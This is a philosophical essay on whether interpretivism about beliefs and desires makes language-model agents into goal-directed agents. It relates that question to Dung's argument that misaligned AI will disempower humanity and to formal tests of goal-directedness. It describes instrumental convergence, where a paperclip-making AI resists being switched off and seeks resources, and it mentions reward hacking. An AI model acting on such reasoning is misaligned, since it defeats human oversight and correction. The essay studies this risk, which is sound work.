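# Are Language Models Agents Because We Can Predict Them by Beliefs and Desires? Interpretivism and the AI Risk Argument

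## Background: explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, and where AI takeover arguments need goals

Programmers often explain the behaviour of AI coding tools as they would explain a colleague's. Suppose a programmer gives a broken application to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. The agent runs the application's automatic tests, gets an error about a missing settings file, searches two folders for the file, and then writes a new one. Asked why, the programmer would probably say that the agent wanted the tests to pass and believed that the file was missing. A listener can infer from this explanation that the agent would not have written a new file if it had found the old one in the second folder, and that it will probably try something else if the tests fail again. But it is not obvious what makes the explanation true, or whether it can be literally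 true of a computer program.

Interpretivism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view, the programmer's answer is true because it works as an explanation, and we don't first have to find a matching item inside the machine.

Some authors call the view interpretationism. Its main competitor is representationalism, on which a believer must have something in the head that represents the fact in question and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Most philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), so interpretivism is the minority position. The encyclopedia illustrates interpretivism with Heddy, who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. For the interpretivist, Heddy believes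 that a hurricane may be coming because that attribution (along with some others) reveals the pattern in what she does. A representationalist would add that she has a representation of the hurricane in her mind. The two views are unlikely to differ about Heddy, but they might differ about an AI system, since anyone can watch what a coding agent does, while finding out what its internal states represent is a hard research problem.

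### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The best-known form of interpretivism, Daniel Dennett's, grew out of a question about prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three ways to do this, which he called stances.

A player taking the physical stance would work out the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the input energy through the circuits until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when it has stopped working, for example because it is unplugged.

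The design stance means predicting a system from what it was built or trained to do. A player who knew a chess computer's program could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move, whatever the machine was made of. The prediction holds only if the machine works as designed. It also requires a program that a person can follow, and Dennett thought that by 1971 even the designers of the best chess computers could no longer predict them this way.

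The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The player ascribes goals to the computer (checkmate, winning pieces, defending its own) and information (the position on the board, perhaps also the player's known weakness for exchanging knights for bishops). The player then works out the best move given those goals, that information and the rules of chess, and expects the computer to make it. Such predictions are risky, because they fail wherever the program has a flaw that a rational player would not have, and because there is often no single best move. They are still very useful. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the player can ignore most legal moves without knowing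 anything about the program.

One person can use the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to improve it, and the physical stance to repair it. Doing so does not commit them to the claim that the computer really believes anything, and in 1971 Dennett declined to make that claim. The player could speak of the computer's "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead of its beliefs and desires and make the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett made the stronger claim that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance. On this account, observers can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Only this later claim is interpretivism, and someone who thinks that chess computers believe nothing could accept everything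 in the 1971 paper.

Dennett also gave a method for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute. The observer attributes those the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The programmer in the opening example reasoned this way. The coding agent had received an error message about a missing file, so it ought to believe that the file was missing. Its job was to repair the application, so it ought to want the tests to pass. Interpretivists disagree about how well such attributions must predict behaviour to count as true.

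### Language models and language-model agents

A coding agent is more complicated than a chess computer, and its main component is a language model. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how language models are made in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes text, often trillions of words, and for each stretch of it computes how probable every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. An algorithm then adjusts the connections slightly to improve the network's predictions. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, can continue any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

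A chat model is a base model that has had further training, called posttraining. Developers first train it on example prompts with good responses, so that it learns the form of a conversation. Then they have people rank its responses and adjust it towards the kind that people prefer, usually those that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers give the most advanced models another round of training to write out a line of reasoning before they answer.

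A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, and often with a memory. When the model produces a command, say to open a folder, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues. The loop can repeat thousands of times. This setup is the only difference between the coding agent in the opening example and a chatbot, but it matters for the question of goals because the agent's output changes files and sends messages, while a chatbot's output only appears on a screen.

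Many people commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy: they dismiss all talk of what language models believe or want on the grounds that a model only predicts the next token. The argument overlooks posttraining, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. I think Millière and Buckner are right, because the same reasoning fails for living things. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but nobody takes that as a complete description of what animals do. Rejecting this argument does not show that language models have beliefs and desires.

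The more AI agents can do, the more behaviour there is to explain, and their abilities have grown quickly. The common measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

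In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

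The intentional stance can explain much more in a week's worth of work than in a single answer. An observer who knows what the agent is trying to achieve can make sense of a long series of commands that would otherwise look unrelated. But METR measures success at tasks that somebody else has set, so a long time horizon is evidence that a system can keep working towards a result for as long as the task lasts, but not that it goes on aiming at anything afterwards.

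### Dung's argument for human disempowerment

That gap matters because arguments for AI takeover are about what AI systems will aim at. The philosopher Leonard Dung set out one of the most explicit of these arguments in the journal *AI and Society* in 2024. It has five premises, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
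2. If humanity is able to build such AI by then, somebody will build it.
3. If somebody builds it, some of the AI with this capability will be misaligned.
4. If there is misaligned AI with this capability, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such an AI tries, humanity will lose its power permanently by 2100.

The conclusion is that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100, by which Dung means that people will no longer be able to determine their own future. Dung regards extinction as the most likely form of disempowerment. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Readers who are unsure can estimate the probability that all five premises are true and use this as a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

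In Dung's usage, an AI is capable of something when it would succeed if it tried, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can beat an ordinary player even if he chooses to lose. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise.

Dung bases Premise 1 mainly on how language models have improved as developers made them larger. Premise 2 rests on commercial and military incentives, and on the number of companies and states that will eventually be able to build powerful systems. Premise 3 rests on the difficulty of specifying what people want and of making sure that a system still pursues it in situations unlike its training; with many developers at work, one failure is enough. Premise 5 is almost true by definition, given what "capable" means, and adds only the date.

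Dung supports Premise 4 with instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. The standard example is a system whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips once it is off, and to acquire resources, because it can turn them into paperclips. A system with a quite different final goal would also have reason to do both.

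Dung does not claim in any of the five premises that the AI will be an agent or have goals of its own. Agency enters the argument through the word "try", which Dung uses to define both capability and alignment. An extremely powerful system that never tried to do anything would be misaligned by Dung's definition, since it would not try to do what its designers want. It might also be capable of disempowering humanity, in the hypothetical sense that it would succeed if it tried. The first three premises could therefore all be true in a world that contained only systems like this one, and humanity would not be disempowered. The argument depends on Premise 4 to supply whatever is needed for a system to try.

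Dung starts from a powerful system with some goal, supposes that the system believes it could take power and would benefit from doing so with acceptable downsides, and concludes that it would try. This applies Dennett's method of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires to a machine that does not exist yet. Dung lets readers substitute "representations" or "belief-like states" for "beliefs" if they prefer.

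Dung explicitly discusses agency in a footnote to the discussion of Premise 1, in response to the objection that AI could disempower humanity only if it were an agent, and that current AI systems are not agents. Dung replies that current systems differ from full agents only in degree. They already show behaviours like reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers intended, and in a sufficiently powerful system such behaviour could plausibly lead to disempowerment. Enough agency might therefore emerge as a by-product of better planning and reasoning. If it does not, people still have incentives to build agents on purpose.

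The spread of coding agents has borne out the remark about incentives. The argument from reward hacking is weaker. If reward hacking by a very powerful system could be catastrophic, people should worry about such systems whether or not they are agents, but this does not show that agency comes in degrees. Interpretivism would give Dung a better argument for that claim, because predictive success comes in degrees. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for readers in AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent, instead of debating whether AI systems will be agents. Someone would still have to say how far along the scale a system must be before it tries to do things in the sense of Premise 4.

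What may be called the interpretivist criterion counts a system as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well enough. The first question is whether meeting this criterion is enough for agency, and the second is whether agency of that sort is enough for the risk argument. The paperclip maker has a reason to resist being switched off only because its goal is persistent and world-directed. A
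 goal is persistent if it keeps guiding behaviour across times, tasks and conversations, and world-directed if it is about how things are outside the task at hand. The coding agent wanted the tests to pass, but that desire may have been neither persistent nor world-directed.

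## What interpretivism requires before a system counts as having beliefs and desires

An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. Lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, he said, but sometimes it gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so the owner should give it a better one. Dennett lists this in *True Believers* with other cases in which talk of beliefs and desires works at least a little, including clams, apple trees and thermostats. Few people would conclude that lightning has desires. Someone who explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires could be making any of these claims:

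- It is useful to attribute beliefs and desires to the system.
- The usefulness of doing so is evidence that the system has beliefs and desires.
- Having beliefs and desires consists in being a system that people can usefully interpret in this way.

The electrician needed only the claim about usefulness, but a representationalist can also accept the claim about evidence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a kind of inner language. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes this view as treating the regularities people see in each other's behaviour as the blurred effect of a hidden process. Predictive success is then evidence of belief, but a scientist who found no such structures in someone's brain would have to withdraw the claim that the person has beliefs.

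Interpretivism is only the claim about what beliefs and desires consist in. Ned Block's and Christopher Peacocke's counterexamples, imagined systems that behave like believers but have the wrong kind of internal workings, target only this claim. But "usefully" is too weak for any serious interpretivist, since lightning would then count as having beliefs and desires. Each version of the view sets a stricter condition.

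### Dennett's rules, and three test cases

Dennett says to attribute to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. It ought to believe every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, someone who has sat in a room for an hour will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

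The observer first attributes basic desires to the system (survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment), then adds desires for whatever it believes is good for it or is the best means to something else it wants. Very specific desires usually depend on language. Nobody could tell from a silent diner's behaviour that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Ordering the meal reveals the desire and partly creates it, because once the diner has named a dish, he has an interest in getting exactly that dish.

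The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, meaning that it never contradicts itself and draws every conclusion relevant to its situation. The observer then relaxes this assumption as the facts require. This method works badly for people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes.

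A system is a believer if these rules make its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable". The predictions do not have to be detailed. An observer who can't predict the words of a politician's speech may still be confident that the politician will side with the unions against his party. But many predictions must succeed, and the observer must learn something new from them. Dennett uses this requirement to exclude the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If someone says the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, they can correctly predict that it will not move. But everybody already knew it would not move, and whoever proposed the belief and the desire chose them to fit that fact.

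A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs, because a person who knows nothing about its mechanism can use the intentional stance to predict when it will turn off the boiler. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he thinks they have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism, connected to different parts, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that some A is too F or too G.

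Dennett then imagines engineers improving the device by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives it another way to learn about the temperature or another use for what it has learned, and makes it harder to find a different job that the same device could do. Eventually it makes sense to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very large one, and finds no point between them at which real belief begins.

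Robert Nozick suggested the objection that whether something is a believer may depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who were good enough at physics could calculate the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, particle by particle. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict people than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. People would then seem to be believers from a human point of view but not from a Martian one.

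Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern in the world they were observing. They can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords when he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision along the route to reach the same prediction, and would find the human's success baffling.

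### When a pattern is real

This reply depends on what it takes for a pattern to exist, which Dennett explained ten years later in *Real Patterns*. His first examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed each one as five black bars on a white background, with more random noise in some than in others. Describing a picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett says the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than this list.

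Suppose noise has changed nine of the dots. The sender can state the rule for the bars and then give the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position among the 900 takes ten bits to specify, so the exceptions take 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than 900 bits. The list of exceptions grows with the noise. For the noisiest picture, the description is no shorter than a list of every dot, so the pattern is gone, even though the same program printed the bars. A pattern can exist even if nobody has found the shorter description, and creatures with different senses might notice patterns that people never see.

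People are often content with a description like "bars, with some noise", and accept a few errors because it is so simple. Explanations by beliefs and desires likewise leave out nearly all the physical detail and are sometimes wrong, but it is far easier to predict that someone will duck when he sees a brick coming at him than to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

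Dennett's other main example puts the human observer in the position of the Martians. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the entire grid without error. A large enough arrangement of cells, perhaps ten trillion of them, can work as a general-purpose computer and therefore play chess. Someone who recognises the chess player can predict what the grid will do by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But it relies on a pattern that is real even though the grid can also be predicted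 cell by cell.

Dennett denies that beliefs and desires exist only relative to an interpreter. People who bet on a real pattern do better than chance. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that they have made money only by selling the patterns, not by betting on them.

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points and not pieces of matter. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, which would make beliefs mere approximations to a more accurate physical truth, while Fred Dretske objected that centres of gravity are perfectly real. The compression test is a fair answer to Smith, since a short description can contain errors and still capture something that a list of physical details does not show.

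A harder case is Dennett's own example of Brown and Jones, who have different schemes for interpreting a woman called Ella. The schemes largely agree and work equally well over the long run, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can attribute the failure to noise, as Brown did on earlier occasions when Jones was right. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, that no deeper fact settles which scheme describes Ella's actual beliefs, and that the observer chooses between them on practical grounds. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretivist, compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

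This brings back some of the dependence on the observer that the Martian argument was supposed to remove. Dennett can say that both patterns exist, and predict as well as they do, whatever anybody thinks. But most people would expect the question of what Ella intended to have an answer, and on this view it may not. The compression test is also too permissive to define belief by itself. A description that saves a single bit picks out a real pattern, and most such patterns have nothing to do with beliefs or desires. (Later researchers have developed formal tests for when a goal explains behaviour.)

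### Why prediction cannot settle beliefs and desires by itself

More than one set of beliefs and desires can predict a system's behaviour perfectly, because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with desires. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defines each in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

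Something other than predictive success has to narrow down a system's beliefs, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can predict the same behavior. A chess player who wins every game may know the rules and want to win, or she may want to lose and believe that whoever gives checkmate has lost. Both interpretations predict exactly the same moves. Dennett's rules of interpretation exclude the second, because a player who has read the rules of chess and seen games end ought to know who wins. Stalnaker addressed the problem by requiring that beliefs carry information, so that under good conditions a system is in a given belief state because what it believes is true.

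The philosopher David Lewis gave the fullest list of such constraints. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, and having to work out from these facts alone what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to find a practical method. His answer was that the correct interpretation is the one that best fits our common-sense principles about people, of which he proposed six.

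Under one of them, the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory, so that what Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of anything he could do then. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of how much Karl desires each outcome multiplied by how likely he thinks it is given the action. The chess player who wants to lose satisfies this principle perfectly.

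The Principle of Charity rules her out. It requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, but he need not agree with his interpreters. The same way of learning from evidence must lead to roughly their beliefs given their evidence, and to roughly Karl's given his. Similarly, one set of basic values must be able to account for both their desires and his. The fit can be loose, since upbringing may affect how hastily Karl generalises or whether he likes raw eel. The remaining four principles concern language and require, for example, that what Karl says should normally express what he believes.

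Lewis later decided that it was a mistake to interpret Karl in isolation. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares him to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is stored in register 17. In a defective calculator, that state may not play its normal role, but it still counts as storing the number because it does so in calculators of that kind. In the same way, Karl has whatever beliefs and desires the best scheme for interpreting humans assigns to his physical state. He might therefore have a desire that doesn't help predict what he does. Dennett's definition uses the most predictive interpretation of the individual system, so it doesn't obviously allow for such a desire.

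### Davidson on rationality, history and language

Davidson began from a similar problem but reached a much more demanding view. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes an interpreter who knows nothing in advance about what a speaker believes, wants or means. The interpreter starts with sentences that the speaker accepts or rejects in response to things they can both perceive, and then has to assume that the speaker is largely rational and largely right. Davidson calls this assumption charity, and he does not present it as a guess about people that could turn out to be false. A belief's identity depends partly on its logical relations to other beliefs, so if a woman believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, an interpreter who takes her to be saying that Tahiti is west of Honolulu has probably misunderstood her. Davidson concludes that a creature's states are not thoughts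 at all if they are too far out of line with the interpreter's standards of rationality.

*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson infers conclusions about the mind from constraints on a successful interpreter. This inference is sound only if being interpretable is part of what it is to have attitudes. If successful interpretation were merely evidence of belief, a creature could have beliefs that no interpreter could ever identify.

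Because beliefs depend on each other in this way, nothing can have just one. A computer can display the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. Davidson denies that it knows this, since it doesn't know what a flight is, or even that Tuesday is a day of the week. The same is true of desires, since wanting to win at chess requires some idea of what winning is in general, and of rules and games. Ordinary desires also compete with one another and weaken after repeated frustration. A program that only plays chess has no other desires that could compete with a desire to win.

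Davidson also requires a history of interaction with the world. He imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and would answer questions in what sounded like English. From the intentional stance, it would be just as predictable as Davidson. But Davidson says it would have no ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects, because it would never have had contact with them. In his view, an artefact could think, provided it had learned from interacting with the world and people could interpret it.

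Davidson's most disputed requirement is language. He holds that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that it can be mistaken, and that it can acquire this understanding only by communicating with others about a world they share. Murphy's lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. If one monkey reacts to a lion in poor light as though it were a gazelle, another can notice that the reaction was wrong. A monkey on its own might suffer for such a mistake but could never recognise it as one.

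In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson retells Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and paws at the trunk of the oak. Malcolm told the story to show that dogs think, and it is natural to say that this dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson answers that a creature can tell things apart without having concepts of them. For example, a horse can distinguish men from other animals even though it doesn't know that every man has a father and a mother.

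In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies (2015) argues that Davidson gives no good reason to deny beliefs to animals without language. Davidson's argument uses the phrase "concept of belief", which can mean several things. If it means the same thing throughout, research on children and animals shows that at least one premise is false. If its meaning shifts, the premises can all be true, but the conclusion does not follow. This criticism, if it succeeds, removes the language requirement but not the others, so the dog would still need a fair number of connected beliefs about cats and trees.

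Lewis complained that Davidson's method relied too heavily on language and neglected the beliefs that people show in the rest of their behaviour. He preferred to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all their behaviour, including speech, and only then settle what their words mean. On that approach, a creature that never speaks could have beliefs.

### How hard each version is to satisfy

The table runs from the easiest condition to the hardest. It starts with two that no major interpretivist accepts as sufficient.

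| What the condition requires | Thermostat | Chess program | Dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some set of beliefs and desires fits the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attributing them gives new predictions | Yes, to someone who doesn't know the mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Dennett: the predictions are reliable and extensive | Barely | Yes, but only about chess | Yes |
| Lewis: the attitudes fit common-sense principles about people | No | Probably not | Probably |
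| Davidson: the system is largely rational and has many connected attitudes, a suitable history and a language | No | No | No |

Lewis did not discuss these three cases, so the entries for his version are inferred from his principles. A thermostat doesn't learn from evidence, and it has no basic values that could also account for human desires. A chess program satisfies the Rationalization Principle well during a game but has the same problems with the Principle of Charity. A dog learns from experience and wants food and comfort. Both of these principles apply to it, though the ones about language don't.

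The order is not strict in every respect. For example, Lewis is more lenient than Dennett towards a defective member of a kind. But the order is clear enough to answer the common complaint that interpretivism's requirements are too easy to meet because they imply that even thermostats have beliefs. This is a fair objection to the first two conditions, and it has some force against Dennett, who accepts that a thermostat is a believer of a very minimal sort. It has no force against Davidson, whose version is more often criticised for excluding dogs.

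If a system meets only an easy condition for having beliefs and desires, attributing them to it helps an observer predict little of what it will do. Knowing that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at twenty degrees lets someone predict only when it will switch the boiler on and off. Someone who knows that a dog wants to catch a cat can expect it to run round a fence, try to squeeze under a gate, or wait at the foot of a tree.

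## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour, and which goal it is

When a coding agent spends an afternoon repairing an application, three explanations fit its behaviour: it wants the tests to pass, it wants its developers to trust it with more access, or it has no goal and has merely learned to respond to certain error messages with certain commands. Dennett leaves the observer to judge which explanation predicts best. Several groups of AI researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation or an experiment.

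### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of hypothesis about the same behaviour. A device hypothesis is a rule that leads directly from the system's inputs to its outputs, such as "if the room is too cold, turn on the heating". An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it. Either kind gives a probability to every sequence of actions the system could perform, so an observer can compare them with Bayes' rule:

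odds of agent to device afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour | agent) ÷ P(behaviour | device)

Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Many goals and devices are possible, so each probability on the right is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible the observer found each one beforehand.

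Suppose an observer watches something move across a grid. At each step it can go in four directions, only one of which is on the shortest route to a place called A, and six times in a row it takes that one. The observer gives a prior probability of 0.99 to a mechanical hypothesis on which all four directions are equally likely. The hypothesis that the thing is heading for A, and picks the best move 80% of the time, gets a prior of only 0.001. (The remaining 0.009 belongs to hypotheses that this example ignores.) Multiplying each prior by the probability of the six moves gives:

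- Mechanism: 0.99 × (1/4)^6 ≈ 0.000242
- Goal A: 0.001 × 0.8^6 ≈ 0.000262

The odds began at 990 to 1 against goal A and are now about 1.08 to 1 in its favour. Each further move towards A multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2, so after ten such moves in total they would be more than 100 to 1. If the three wrong directions share the remaining 20% equally, one wrong move divides the odds by 3.75, which more than cancels one move towards A.

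Suppose there is also a place B directly behind A, and the hypothesis that the thing is heading for B also has a prior of 0.001. The same six moves are the best way to reach B. The odds that the thing has some goal double to about 2.2 to 1, but A and B remain equally likely however many moves the observer sees on the way to A. If B had started with a tenth of A's prior, it would still be a tenth as likely as A. To tell A and B apart, the observer has to see what the thing does at A. If it can either stop there or leave in any of three directions, continuing towards B is twelve times as likely under goal B (0.8) as under goal A (0.2 ÷ 3).

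For the coding agent, goal A could be passing the tests and goal B could be gaining the developers' trust. An afternoon of good work would then be strong evidence that the agent has one of these goals, but no evidence about which one.

The mechanical hypothesis in this example is a weak alternative. If all six moves had been due east, the rule "keep going the same way" would have predicted them at least as well as goal A. Orseau and colleagues therefore considered a large number of mechanical rules. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle can be treated as an agent that wants one of the balloons, or as a device that follows a fixed rule based only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. More than 100 trillion such rules are possible. The researchers sent the triangle along various paths and calculated which kind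 of hypothesis explained each path better.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned towards another | Agent | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
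| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

An agent explains the path with the change of direction better than a device does only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. If agents could not switch goals, a device would explain the path better. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test even if its goals do not last.

A system that only reacts to its inputs can also count as an agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This resembles Dennett's compression test for real patterns, except that the goal has to be a better explanation than the alternatives, not just shorter than a list of every detail.

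The choice of prior can greatly affect the result. A natural choice gives shorter computer programs more weight. But a device program could include a general method for pursuing goals, and so imitate any agent exactly. The agent hypothesis's advantage could then never exceed the penalty for the extra code that method needs. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises slow programs, but this might make everything look like an agent unless they also penalise agents to compensate. They conclude that people can describe any physical system as an agent or as a device, and that the probability their formula gives depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. In the grid example, a few more moves would outweigh almost any prior against the thing having a goal, but until it reaches A, whether A or B is the more probable goal depends entirely on the prior.

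### Changing what the actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would act differently in a world where its actions had different effects. The paper criticises Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but it fails the paper's test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

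In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%, so a mouse that wants cheese will choose right, but so will a mouse that always goes right. To tell them apart, an experimenter could put the cheese on the left in most trials and let the mouse find this out. A mouse that wants cheese will change direction. It will also change direction if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

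The same method can show whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Prediction alone would not have revealed this, because in the original set-up a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to be on the right do the same thing. Similarly, someone could tell the coding agent that the application no longer reads its settings file. If the agent was writing the file only to repair the application, it should stop.

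Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must choose optimally in every situation, the experimenter must be able to change how each part of the situation responds to the others, and the agents must learn about the changes. Some of the results are surprising. A thermostat is not an agent under this test, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding them for good results, because the training process adapts but the finished system usually does not.

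Language models are less like thermostats in this respect, because they can respond to new information in the prompt even though their weights stay fixed after training. In the blog series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues put language models in the most adaptable of Dennett's classes of agent, those that can learn from others. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and suggest measuring a system's coherence by how similar its goal is from one decision to the next.

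MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a numerical score where Kenton and colleagues had only a yes or no. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since an agent may be bad at getting what it wants, the observer considers every level of competence. In a single decision, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random choice and rises as the agent gets better at choosing. The observer uses whichever β fits best:

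score = average of [log P(choice | goal, best β) − log(1 ÷ number of options)]

When a system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms in brackets before averaging. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures only how unlikely the mouse's record with cheese is to be an accident. No system can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect.

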